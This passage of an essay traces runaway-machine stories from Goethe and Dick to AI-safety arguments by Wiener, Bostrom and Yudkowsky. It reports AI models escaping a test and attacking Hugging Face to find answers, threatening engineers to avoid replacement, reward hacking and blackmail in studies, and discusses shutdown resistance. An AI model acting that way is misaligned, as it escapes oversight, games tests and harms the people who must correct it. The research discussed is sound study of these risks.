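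His team decides to find out in a test away from Earth. They put the new system, Spartacus, in charge of a space station called Janus and, according to FictionDB's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979), program it with a survival instinct. The team will then attack Spartacus and watch how it responds. The publisher's description of Hoshino's comic-book version, *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, mentions a series of escalating tests. If Spartacus gets out of hand, the team can shut it down or, as a last resort, destroy the station.

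A chapter that Baen Books has published online describes the resources available to the machine on Janus, a wheel about a mile and a half across with towns, farms and lakes inside the rim. One plant extracts aluminium, titanium and iron from lunar material, and another makes electrical, electronic and mechanical devices without human workers. Both draw power directly from the Sun, with a fusion reactor as a backup. The staff call the plants Pittsburgh and Detroit, which by coincidence are also the cities whose factories go to war in "Autofac".

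The equipment makes the test realistic, because a system that managed the Earth would control factories and power stations too. It also gives Spartacus the means to build defences. During training, even though he has just heard a lecture on a fully automatic plant for making mechanical devices, one of Dyer's team complains about having to learn to shoot and asks whether a computer is supposed to grow arms and legs.

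The survival instinct limits what the team can learn. If Spartacus resists shutdown, it may do so only because they built the instinct in, and they still won't know whether a system without one would come to resist for other reasons. The design makes more sense as a test of the worst case. If the team can switch off a machine they have equipped and provoked this way, they can be more confident that they could switch off a milder one. But the machine may also learn to defend itself from repeated attacks, as Pohl's underground factory did.

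Isolating Spartacus on the station may not protect the Earth. The summary of the novel in Hogan's *Cyber Rogues* (2015), a reissue, raises the possibility that Spartacus will carry the fight there. The team members are less protected because they have to live on the station, and Spartacus proves harder to shut down than they had planned.

### How the machines stop

The table sets these five works beside the four main ones about machines whose work does not end.

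| Work | Order | Missing limit | Means of stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goethe, *Der Zauberlehrling* (1797) | Carry water for the bath | How much is enough | Commands and a hatchet fail; the master's spell works | The flooding ends |
| Dick, "Autofac" (1955) | Supply people until outside production takes over | How much of the planet to use; a way to decline | Argument and force fail; factories fight over tungsten | The network is in ruins, but a buried line sends out seeds |
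| Pohl, "The Waging of the Peace" (1959) | Make and ship consumer goods | What to do when nobody buys | Armed attack and cutting off supplies both fail | The factory makes goods from force fields |
| Lantz, *Universal Paperclips* (2017) | Make paperclips | Any final number | Nobody stops it; matter runs out | The universe becomes paperclips |
| Jacobs, "The Monkey's Paw" (1902) | Provide £200 | How the money may come | A later wish | The knocking stops; the son stays dead |
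| Asimov, "Runaround" (1942) | Fetch selenium | How much risk to take; when to give up | Recall and added danger fail; a higher-priority rule works | The robot saves Powell |
| Williamson, "With Folded Hands ..." (1947) | Serve, obey and guard people from harm | How much protection people want | An attack on the centre fails | The humanoids stay in control |
| Hogan, *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1979) | Clear a lunar ridge | The safety of people nearby | Makers test a successor on a station they can destroy | Shutdown proves difficult |
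| *Doctor Who*, "The Girl in the Fireplace" (2006) | Repair the ship | What may serve as a part | The Doctor cuts the droids off from the ship | The droids shut down; the crew are already dead |

Force is the least successful way to stop these machines. It turns Goethe's broom into two, leads Pohl's factory to learn to defend itself and leaves Wing IV unharmed. The Doctor uses force on a window rather than on the droids. After they go through it to a ball at Versailles to seize Madame de Pompadour, he crashes through behind them, which destroys their way back. Their only job concerns a ship they can no longer reach, so they shut down. Pohl's besiegers try something similar when they cut off the factory's supplies, but the factory finds a substitute for raw materials, while the droids have none for the ship. The droids are wrong to think they are stranded, because another window still works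 in Madame de Pompadour's old fireplace, which she has moved to Versailles.

Arguing with a machine fails when the argument appeals to something the machine has no rule about. In "Autofac", O'Neill refuses the milk, but this has no effect because the factory's instructions concern what people need. Powell gets nowhere by shouting "Come here", but succeeds when he shouts that he is dying. This is no better as an argument, but a robot that follows the first rule has to act on it.

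The other methods that work also use something the machine already responds to. The master in Goethe's poem knows the right spell, Mr White has a wish left, and O'Neill exploits the factories' need for tungsten. Stopping a machine this way requires knowing what it responds to, and Powell spends hours working that out while the station's protection fails.

Stopping a machine by outside authority does the least damage, but someone has to hold that authority and be there to use it. Goethe's sorcerer comes home in time, but the Institute in "Autofac" lost contact with its network during the war, and Sledge gave up his authority on purpose. Machines can also stop without any authority, because they fight each other or run out of material, but this happens late. O'Neill's settlements are in ruins by the time the factories have finished fighting, and the AI in *Universal Paperclips* runs out of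 material only after it has used up every human.

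## What studies of science fiction can and cannot tell us

Each of the nine works in the table was chosen because it has a machine or charm that follows an order badly or is hard to stop, so counting how they end can't show how common such machines are in fiction, let alone outside it. Some researchers have gone through larger collections of stories, either to sort them by theme or to turn them into test questions for AI systems.

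### Sorting stories by theme

Marcia Ascher's *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, an early survey published in the December 1962 issue of *Computers and Automation*, sorted nearly thirty stories under headings such as creativity, social responsibility and the domination of man by machines. Ascher, who taught mathematics and physics at Ithaca College, thought that machines turning on their makers had stopped being a major theme, because computers in stories usually can't move about and Asimov's laws had made the obedient robot popular. The more common message was that people remain responsible for what they build and for the instructions they give it.

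Ascher's closest heading to the runaway task is "Literal Fulfilment", which covers two stories. In one, somebody leaves a small detail out of a railway's scheduling program, and confusion follows. In the other, "Dumb Waiter", a computer system that runs most of a city's routine tasks gets in the way when residents try to return three years after a war drove them out. The second story sounds much closer to "Autofac", but Ascher attributes the trouble in both to the literal way computers take instructions. She gives no counts, so her judgement of which themes are major is an informed impression.

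She also quotes a newspaper editorial reassuring nervous readers that "one can always pull out the plug." O'Neill does not know how to shut off the machines in his story.

### A benchmark made from remembered plots

*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) covers far more works, but the researchers, from Google DeepMind and Princeton University, did not read them for the study. They asked a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. It produced 824 titles, including films, television series, novels and 95 scientific books. For each title, the model recalled the decisions, described the situation and what the machine did, and made up alternative actions, some good and some bad. This gave 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers. The model also wrote rules that would have prevented the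 bad decisions, and the researchers combined these into lists called constitutions.

The results that people are likely to quote come from a much smaller set of 51 questions about six works. Three people marked the 264 possible answers as desirable or undesirable, and the main figures use only the 189 answers on which all three agreed. By that standard, the fictional machines chose well 21.2% of the time. Without a constitution, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the human verdicts on 79.4% of the answers, and with the best constitution it matched them on 95.8%. Random guessing would match about 52%.

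The 21.2% describes what characters did at a turning point in a plot. The other two figures measure how often Gemini sorted written answers the way three people had. Gemini never had to carry out a task, and a model that sorts answers well could still act badly when it does.

The rise from 79.4% to 95.8% is also hard to interpret, because the question changed. Without a constitution, Gemini had to judge whether an answer was desirable. With one, it had to judge whether the answer broke the rules, which Sermanet and colleagues concede is usually more straightforward. A constitution containing only an instruction to do what is best for humanity scored 91.0%, so much of the gain may come from the easier question. In the main results, the 95.8% came from Asimov's three laws after one round of amendments by the model. One of the six test works is "Runaround", the story in which those laws go wrong.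 When the researchers told Gemini to swap good and bad, agreement under the amended laws fell to 45.0%. Under the same instruction, agreement with a list of 128 rules was 92.3%, but the list was about as long as a short novel.

Working from memory also introduced errors. In the question about *The Terminator*, the defence computer Skynet plans a nuclear strike because its logic requires it to preserve life on the planet. Sermanet and colleagues point out that in the film it sees people as a threat to itself. They argue that an altered plot can pose an equally difficult dilemma, which is fair if the purpose is to test a model. The error matters more to anyone using the collection to learn what fiction contains, because it turns a machine defending itself into one that protects too much, like Williamson's humanoids. The model may also have answered better because it knew the stories, even though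 the researchers removed the characters' names.

Neither Ascher nor the benchmark counts runaway tasks separately. In a further analysis, a language model tagged the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. Misinterpreted directives were the most common reason at 14.8%, followed by utilitarian calculation at 14.6% and conflicting goals at 11.9%. Self-preservation accounted for 5.1%. None of the ten most common tags describes a machine that carries on too long, but this doesn't show that such machines are rare in fiction. The tags cover reasons for bad decisions, and Goethe's broom would be hard to tag because it makes one reasonable decision and keeps to it.

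Sermanet and colleagues also argue that a machine with broad abilities would naturally have common sense, so it would be unlikely to turn the world into paperclips. Part of their evidence is that Gemini rejected the answers that put paperclips before people when it was given a question taken from *Superintelligence*, a non-fiction book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But the question itself mentions converting humans into paperclips, so Gemini only had to recognise that an option was appalling. A machine could also recognise that an action is appalling and still take it, just as players of *Universal Paperclips* release the HypnoDrones even though they understand what the drones are for.

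### The objection that stories are not evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, calls the mistake of treating a plot as a precedent "generalization from fictional evidence". He first used the term in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, and developed the idea in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He argues, in part, that writers choose what happens in a story for dramatic effect. He borrows an example from Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an extinction may be likelier than a war in which human heroes defeat robots, but it would be dull to watch.

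Yudkowsky thinks that correcting for drama is not enough, because a storyteller also has to commit to specific details. He parodies a story that doesn't, in which the hero's weapon has a 30% chance of being a titanium sword and a 20% chance of being a crowbar. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but the whole sequence of events less likely. The plot of "Autofac" depends on a world war, a factory network that survives it, an institute that loses contact and two factories short of the same metal.

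Yudkowsky measures the evidence an idea needs in bits, each of which doubles the odds in its favour. A scenario as specific as *The Matrix* might need 98 bits before it deserved attention and only a handful more to become nearly certain. People who open a discussion by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* have therefore skipped nearly all the evidence needed. Yudkowsky admits that he has argued from fiction himself. He once defended a point about brain implants by protesting that a character in a Vernor Vinge novel had lost most of his hardware, and then realised that he was using a fictional character's medical condition as evidence.

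Wei Dai's *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010) accepts most of this but distinguishes insight from evidence. A story can draw people's attention to a possibility they should already have been taking seriously, whereas a reasoner with unlimited computing power would have thought of every possibility and would learn nothing from a novel. One commenter objected that in a sane world, serious analysis would do this instead of storytelling. That is a reasonable complaint about how people divide their time, but it doesn't make an insight wrong when a story supplies it first.

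An engineer can use a story to check a design without believing that the story predicts anything. Anyone who has written a shutdown rule can check it against "Autofac" by asking whether the machine's own work could prevent the shutdown condition from ever arising. If it could, the rule is faulty, however unlikely the war in Dick's story may be. Yudkowsky's objection applies to the full plot, but the check relies on only this one mechanism, which requires far fewer assumptions.

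Sermanet and colleagues similarly defend their benchmark as a supplement to tests drawn from real life. They report that constitutions derived from fiction were among the best performers on another benchmark, which draws mostly on real images and hospital records of injuries but also includes the science-fiction questions. They acknowledge that writers' need to entertain may draw attention away from the mundane problems that real robots could face. Tests taken from stories will probably include many dramatic scenarios, such as a besieged factory, and few mundane ones, such as a program that runs up a bill overnight.

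### Goethe in a policy argument

In August 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote that *Der Zauberlehrling* "captures the current state of AI alignment". Its commentary discusses the poem alongside OpenAI's disclosure that an AI model had escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to the foundation, the model did this to find the answers to the test. The agents were on the open internet for six days before anyone detected them. The foundation adds that other developers had reported similar escapes, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had documented ten cases of AI systems taking unsanctioned actions online.

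The incidents are the part of the argument that bears on how likely such failures are, and they would be just as worrying if Goethe had never written the poem. The poem helps readers see them as a single pattern, but it fits only loosely. Goethe's apprentice notices the trouble at once, but nobody noticed these agents for days, so the sleeping Mickey is a better match. An agent that looks for the answers to its own test is gaming the specification, which it could do without working past the point where it should stop. Goethe's remedy of leaving magic to the masters also fits poorly, because the company that lost track of these agents is about as expert as any.

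### Whether the stories teach the machines

Stories may also influence AI systems directly, because developers train language models on text that includes fiction about AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a model learns from its training data that powerful AI tends to misbehave and then misbehaves itself. Euronews (2026) reported in May that Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil" for Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatening engineers in tests when told that they might replace it.

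*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 study by Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether training a model on documents that discuss a behaviour without demonstrating it changes how often the model does it. The behaviour was reward hacking, which is specification gaming in pursuit of a high score. The researchers had a model write two sets of documents, one portraying Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other as never doing it. After further training on the first set, one of the most capable models reward-hacked in 9.1% of its responses, up from 4.7%. The second set lowered the rate to 3.5%. In another model the first set caused no increase, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

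The paper describes the results as preliminary and the volume of text, up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words), as a key limitation. The worst behaviour, tampering with the code that graded the answers, occurred in only 0.09% of attempts even after training on the first set. It almost vanished after realistic post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to behave as an assistant.

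In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents. In one model's documents AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. Each model then answered questions that offered an acceptable action and a harmful but tempting one, such as secretly designing its successor to share its own goals. The artificial documents covered the situations in only some of the questions, so the researchers could test whether any effect spread to the rest.

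| What the model read about AI | Harmful choices, situations covered by the documents | Harmful choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to the held-back questions. The bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over, and after post-training, the model trained on them made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary model. Removing discussion of AI helped, but the filter removed news and research as well as stories about HAL 9000, so the improvement can't be attributed to the missing fiction. The models were far smaller than current commercial ones, and they chose between two written options instead of carrying out a task. The temptations the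 researchers describe include avoiding shutdown but not continuing a finished task.

Tice and colleagues also tried stories, including public-domain novels rewritten to add a kindly AI. In their version of *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck has a steadfast AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the artificial documents. Most of a novel is about scenery and other characters, and the artificial documents were closer to the test questions.

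Anthropic had better results with fiction. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied scenarios in which a model could blackmail an engineer or sabotage research to reach its goal. They think their earlier safety training, which was almost all chat, didn't adequately cover acting through tools, so the model fell back on expectations "most likely" learned from science fiction. In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a different character. Training on stories about well-behaved AI reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on a larger set that combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

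Neither the change of name nor the new stories shows that old science fiction caused the problem, because an intervention can reduce misbehaviour whatever caused it. Kutasov and colleagues also brought misbehaviour in their test scenarios close to zero with conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas, none of which contained stories about AI. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with science fiction and one without. Tice and colleagues' filter comes closest to that, but it removes too much other material.

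*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests filtering out text about "AI doom", though this might reduce a model's abilities. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding examples of AI behaving well worked much better than filtering. Many of those examples describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. A model can hardly learn to do this from text that never mentions the option.

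## Thought experiments from the bottle factory to the paperclip maximiser

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) borrowed from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice without relying on its plot, setting out the conditions under which a real machine could cause the same trouble. He argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change what it does. Wiener first gave the article as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* printed it the following May.

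His counterexample was a program that played draughts. The programmer chose the factors it should consider, such as the value of the pieces and their freedom to move, but the program worked out from past games how much each factor should count. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer couldn't foresee.

### A warning that comes too late

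Wiener's main concern was that a machine may finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so, when criticism comes too late to help. He compared the people in charge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who can't stand up because he gets no feedback from them about his position. Someone with a working off switch can be just as helpless, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

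In Norbert Wiener's best-known example, somebody programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The factory may make so many unsold bottles that the owner goes bankrupt before learning he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The factory is a poor example of a machine that is too fast for people. Bottles pile up in a warehouse where anyone can see them, and a monthly stock count would have saved the owner. He lacks information rather than quick reactions, as the comparison with ataxia suggests. The factory also doesn't hide its output or resist being switched off. The example does show that an off switch is useful only to someone who can find out when to use it.

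Speed matters more in Wiener's other example, a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning left out something the country cared about, the machine might sacrifice the nation to win under those rules. There would be no gradual warning like the growing pile of bottles, and nobody could take back the missiles.

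Wiener concludes that people who use a machine they can't effectively interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. His argument applies only when the purpose is incomplete and people have no chance to correct it. If they can check and stop the machine at every step, a badly worded order wastes some work but does little other harm.

### Wiener's handle

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener returned to "The Monkey's Paw" and the sorcerer's apprentice. Magic in such tales grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected automation to be just as literal, especially with machines that learn. He explained that people can usually get roughly what they want without asking for it precisely, because they compare each intermediate result with what they expected and turn back if something looks wrong. They lose the chance to turn back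 when a machine does this checking internally and nobody can inspect it until it has finished.

His remedy was to keep a person in that loop. He wrote that he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over when he saw a tree coming. The handle helps because the passenger can see the tree and knows what hitting it would mean. It would have helped the owner of the bottle factory less, because the owner didn't know that anything was wrong. The remedy therefore also requires the machine to work in stages that people can inspect and at a pace they can follow, which reduces some of the speed that made the machine attractive.

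Wiener had less faith in fail-safe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. A pump can be designed to empty itself when it breaks rather than explode, but only if its designer knows that it might explode. He thought such devices were of very little value against a danger nobody had recognised. Instead, he wanted engineers to get used to stating human purposes fully. He believed vague purposes had done little damage in the past because people lacked the means to carry them out.

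### Minsky's mathematical machine

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, usually gets the credit for a more extreme example, in which a machine asked to settle a mathematical conjecture takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for the job. The conjecture is generally the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved statement that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed.

The best evidence that the idea was Minsky's comes from other people's memories. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, recalls that in about 1990 Minsky, then chair of his doctoral committee, remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess might convert the resources of the universe into computers as a step towards that goal. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, describes a "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" in which a machine converts the solar system into computers and kills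 everyone in the process. As he recalls, he first heard the idea from Minsky in slightly different words. The two accounts describe the same mechanism with different tasks and scales, so the attribution is probably right even if the familiar wording isn't Minsky's.

Minsky makes a milder point in a text he certainly wrote, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"* (1984). He looks forward to programs that take a statement of what somebody wants and write the code themselves, much as coding agents now do. He warns that the more freedom people give a servant to choose the means, the more likely they are to discover too late that it misunderstood the goal. He cites the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", but doesn't mention a conjecture or a planet of computers.

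In the mathematical example, one correct proof completes the task, whereas the bottle factory's order for maximum productivity has no end. The machine's effort still has no limit because the example assumes that more computing always improves the chance of success, that the machine can get more of it, and that nothing in its goal counts against taking it.

The first assumption is reasonable for a problem mathematicians have failed to solve since the nineteenth century. AI systems now work on mathematics of this kind. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, an unreleased research version of Claude made significant progress on a related problem about prime numbers, though not on the hypothesis itself. The assignment is therefore quite ordinary, so the argument depends much more on whether a machine could acquire computers nobody had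 given it.

Yudkowsky examined the last assumption in 2001. People want a proof for some further reason. They want someone to be there to read it, and they don't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. That context is lost if a designer makes the proof the machine's ultimate goal. His solution was to keep the proof as a means of helping the person who asked for it, so that killing that person would defeat the machine's goal. He also suggested a crude safeguard for a machine that doesn't predict far enough ahead. Before acting, it could check how many grams of matter the action would affect, and predict the consequences more carefully if the number was large.

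### Bostrom's paperclips

Nick Bostrom made the idea of a machine with an arbitrary goal famous. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom sees no reason why one couldn't have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible and resist any attempt to change it. He later suggests that this might happen if well-meaning programmers made a serious mistake in designing the goal. The machine would then turn "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

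His argument has four main premises:

1. A machine can combine great intelligence with any goal, however pointless.
2. The first superintelligence could bring about almost any outcome and defeat attempts to stop it.
3. It would not change its own top goal.
4. More resources would always serve that goal.

The last premise is true of paperclips by design. The first is about what is possible, so it can be true even if no method of building AI would produce such a machine.

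The premise about power is a prediction, and Bostrom hedges it with "quite possibly". It is most plausible if AI goes from human level to superintelligence in days rather than years, which he thought could happen. If progress were slower and several developers had similarly powerful systems, a paperclip machine would have to compete for metal with systems that had other goals.

Bostrom supports the remaining premise with an argument about friendship. Someone who cares about you wouldn't take a pill that made him want to hurt you, because he would judge the pill by what he cares about now. A paperclip machine would likewise reject a change of goal that led to fewer paperclips. Bostrom limits this argument to systems with a clearly identified top goal, and he admits that people may not have one. Developers train a language model on text and examples rather than writing a single top goal into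 it, then test it to find out what it tends to do. How far the argument applies to such a model is an open question.

Bostrom nevertheless recommended building a superintelligence with an explicit top goal, because the same stability would keep a friendly machine friendly. He concluded that people should develop superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, partly because it could protect them from other dangers, such as weapons based on nanotechnology.

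### Exactly one million

Asking for fewer paperclips might not solve the problem. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers a machine that has to make at least one million. He argues that it might keep going after a million, because its senses or memory could be wrong and making extra paperclips reduces the chance that it has made too few.

Bostrom then changes the order to exactly one million, so that an extra paperclip would count as a failure. The machine now stops making paperclips but keeps working because, as with Arbital's cauldron, no check can make it completely certain that it has succeeded. It can count the paperclips repeatedly, inspect each one for defects and build more computers to look for obscure ways it might have failed.

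Yudkowsky had reached a different result in 2001 by leaving out the machine's doubt about whether it had met its goal. He considered a goal that nothing can undo once it is met. Every action is then worth nothing to the machine, so it has no reason even to preserve itself. He thought it would probably fall idle, act at random or continue with some leftover step that it had failed to cancel. The two results differ because a goal such as making a million paperclips is about what exists in the world, and the machine has only its own evidence that the paperclips exist.

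The million-paperclip case depends on a maximiser that gives no weight to its own effort. A factory manager with the same order would stop after two or three counts, because the remaining doubt would not justify the effort of another. The example is therefore more useful as a warning about one way of making decisions than as a prediction about every machine with a production target.

### A goal nobody chose

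Bostrom may not have been the first to use paperclips as the example. In a message to the Extropians mailing list on 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky mentioned a machine intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of them. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Germany that opened in late July, but he must have written it earlier. In 2023, Yudkowsky offered $200 to anyone who could find an even earlier message that he remembered sending.

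Successive versions of the wiki entry at LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, differ on who originated the paperclip maximiser. One credits Bostrom, another traces the idea to conversations between the two men, and a later one credits Yudkowsky. The editors also renamed the example the "squiggle maximiser", after tiny molecular shapes that a machine might come to value, because they thought paperclips had misled people about its meaning.

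In Bostrom's version, programmers choose a bad goal, which people in the field call an *outer alignment* failure. Yudkowsky has since said that he had in mind an *inner alignment* failure, in which the programmers give the machine some other goal, but it internally develops one that nobody chose and that looks arbitrary to people. Similarly, parents might pay a child for good marks because they want her to learn, and she comes to care about the money.

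It is unclear from the surviving message what Yudkowsky originally meant, because the paperclips appear only in passing, with no explanation of how the machine got its goal. Bostrom does explain this in his paper, and he blames the designers. The two arguments are different even though both use paperclips, whoever thought of the example first.

The two problems also call for different remedies. If people chose the wrong goal, they can choose a better one, perhaps with a limit on quantity, time or effort. If training produced a goal that nobody chose, rewriting the order may achieve little, because the machine's goal isn't to carry it out. A machine whose goal is to make squiggles won't stop because its order sets a limit of a million paperclips. Its developers would have to change the training or find a way to check what goal it had produced. Wiener's handle could help in either case, provided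 the machine doesn't interfere with it.

### A machine that understands the request

Many people object that a machine clever enough to turn the Earth into paperclips would know that nobody wanted this. Yudkowsky made much the same point about the Riemann hypothesis in 2001, but he was discussing a machine that already had a friendly goal. He wrote that a machine capable of dismantling the solar system would notice that doing so was unfriendly, and that milder mistakes would turn up in the laboratory first. Knowing that people would object matters to that machine because it cares about them.

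Bostrom replies in *Superintelligence* that a machine may understand what its programmers meant and still pursue what they wrote. A taxi driver paid by the mile may likewise take a long route even though he knows that his passenger would prefer the short one. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for a result that fits the written goal but not the intended one, and *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI, applies the term to Williamson's humanoids.

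The reply shows that understanding isn't enough, but not that a machine will ignore what it understands. Bostrom himself proposed in 2003 that a superintelligence could help people work out the real intention behind a request. The idea sounds less remote now that language models can often tell what a vague request means. A developer can try to train a model to act on that meaning, which Minsky couldn't have done with a chess program.

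Acting on what somebody meant also requires judgement, and a machine with judgement may decide that its owner is wrong. Wiener had this difficulty in mind when he wrote that complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. The objection has become stronger since 2003 as a point about what machines can understand. But people still disagree about whether training can make machines act on that understanding reliably, even when another action would score better, and argument alone can't settle this.

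### A machine nobody would order

Another objection is that nobody would build anything so single-minded. In 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that making the Riemann hypothesis a machine's only ultimate goal would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". Minsky also found such disasters hard to take seriously, because he expected developers to test a system thoroughly before using it.

The reply on LessWrong is that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to give a machine that goal. They stand in for any goal that leaves out most of what people value, and people pursue narrow goals all the time. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory, for example, wanted high productivity, as owners normally do. Yudkowsky also noticed that people who worried about controlling AI often proposed giving the machine a fixed, limited aim as its ultimate goal. They thought a rigid goal would leave fewer loopholes, but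 it also leaves out the reasons behind the aim. The objection that nobody would choose the paperclip goal also doesn't apply to the reading in which the machine has a goal nobody chose.

Testing is a better answer than good sense, but tests can fail too. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a test environment. But people discovered it, and the damage fell far short of catastrophe. This fits Yudkowsky's early expectation that smaller failures would come first, though it doesn't guarantee that they always will.

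Drexler questions whether a superintelligence has to be an agent. In 2015, he proposed specialised problem-solvers that work with the resources they are given and finish by delivering an answer. He accepted that people might combine safe components into a dangerous system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he argued that the AI systems built since the early debates should change how people expect superintelligence to emerge and work.

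Companies now sell agents as well as chatbots, so it is no longer plausible that nobody would build a machine that acts on its own for long periods. But a coding agent that takes new instructions halfway through a job is still very different from a paperclip maximiser, and people disagree about whether stronger systems will resemble one.

### Helpers the machine can't trust

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, accepts the premise of a single-minded machine but asks whether it would take over the world. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), he supposes that a paperclip machine isn't yet good at seizing resources. It could create a system that specialises in gaining power, or turn part of itself into one. But that system might take the resources for its own ends, so the paperclip machine would have the same problem with its helper that people have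 with AI. If it can't solve that problem, it may do better by not building the helper and making paperclips with the resources it already has.

The argument applies only if the helper has a different goal, or if the machine can't be sure that the helper has the same one. Yudkowsky's 2001 analysis suggests that a system whose only aim is to see its goal achieved doesn't need to achieve it itself. A newcomer from another star with the same goal would do just as well. If a maximiser could reliably copy its goal into other machines, those machines would pose no threat to the goal, even if they were far stronger than the maximiser.

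The exact wording of the goal also affects whether copies of the machine would compete. If the goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist, a faithful copy is an ally. But LessWrong describes a machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in its own collection, and two machines with that goal would compete for the same wire, as Dick's factories did for tungsten.

Whether Gans is right therefore depends largely on whether a machine could check its helpers' goals better than people can check the machine's, and nobody knows whether it could. It might be able to inspect its own code and run exact copies of itself, but if training produced its goal, it may be unable to tell precisely what that goal is. It might also take the risk and lose to its helpers, which wouldn't necessarily leave people any better off. Even if the risk from its helpers held a maximiser back, the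 bottle factory could still ruin its owner with the machines it already has.

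## Why a limited goal can still call for unlimited effort

Arbital's broom, which has to fill one cauldron by one o'clock, keeps pouring because it can never be certain that it has succeeded. Bostrom's machine keeps counting its million paperclips for the same reason. The broom's job has a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by the deadline and 0 otherwise, so a maximiser can gain only by making it more likely that the cauldron will be full enough.

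### What one more bucket is worth

In an example with invented numbers, the cauldron looks full, but the broom assigns a 1% chance that it isn't, because its camera or memory may be faulty. Each extra bucket halves the remaining doubt. Expected utility is the probability that the cauldron is full, so it starts at 0.99, rises to 0.995 with the first extra bucket, and is 1 − 0.01/2ⁿ after *n* extra buckets, which never reaches 1. After twenty extra buckets the doubt is about one in 100 million, and the twenty-first still reduces it. If pouring doesn't lower the broom's utility, any gain is reason enough to continue.

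Now suppose the owner charges the broom 0.0001 for each bucket.

| Extra bucket | Doubt left afterwards | Gain in expected utility | Gain after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.005000 | 0.004900 |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.002500 | 0.002400 |
| 3 | 0.125% | 0.001250 | 0.001150 |
| 4 | 0.063% | 0.000625 | 0.000525 |
| 5 | 0.031% | 0.000313 | 0.000213 |
| 6 | 0.016% | 0.000156 | 0.000056 |
| 7 | 0.008% | 0.000078 | −0.000022 |

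The penalty for pouring a seventh bucket is larger than the gain, so the broom stops after six. The exact size of the penalty matters less than having one. With a penalty a tenth as large, the broom would pour only three more buckets, because the gains shrink so quickly.

By itself, the deadline limits how long the broom can work but not how much it does in that time. In *AI Alignment*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's transcript of a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky imagines a robot with galactic-scale technology dumping enormous volumes of water on the cauldron to make it very slightly more likely to be full. He also recalls Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, remarking that Asimov's first law makes the others irrelevant, because there is always some tiny chance that a person will come to harm. Williamson's humanoids follow the same reasoning when they forbid anything that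 might hurt somebody.

### Everything else the owner cares about

The order's other fault, which Soares pointed out, is that it leaves out most of what the owner wants. Yudkowsky jokingly suggests a fuller scoring, with 1 point for a full cauldron, a loss of 10 for a flooded workshop, a bonus of 0.2 if the result is funny and a loss of at least 1,000 if someone dies. Leaving out the rest does little harm if the robot can only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, since filling it is best under both the order and the fuller scoring. Once the robot can also keep pouring, the best action differs between the two.

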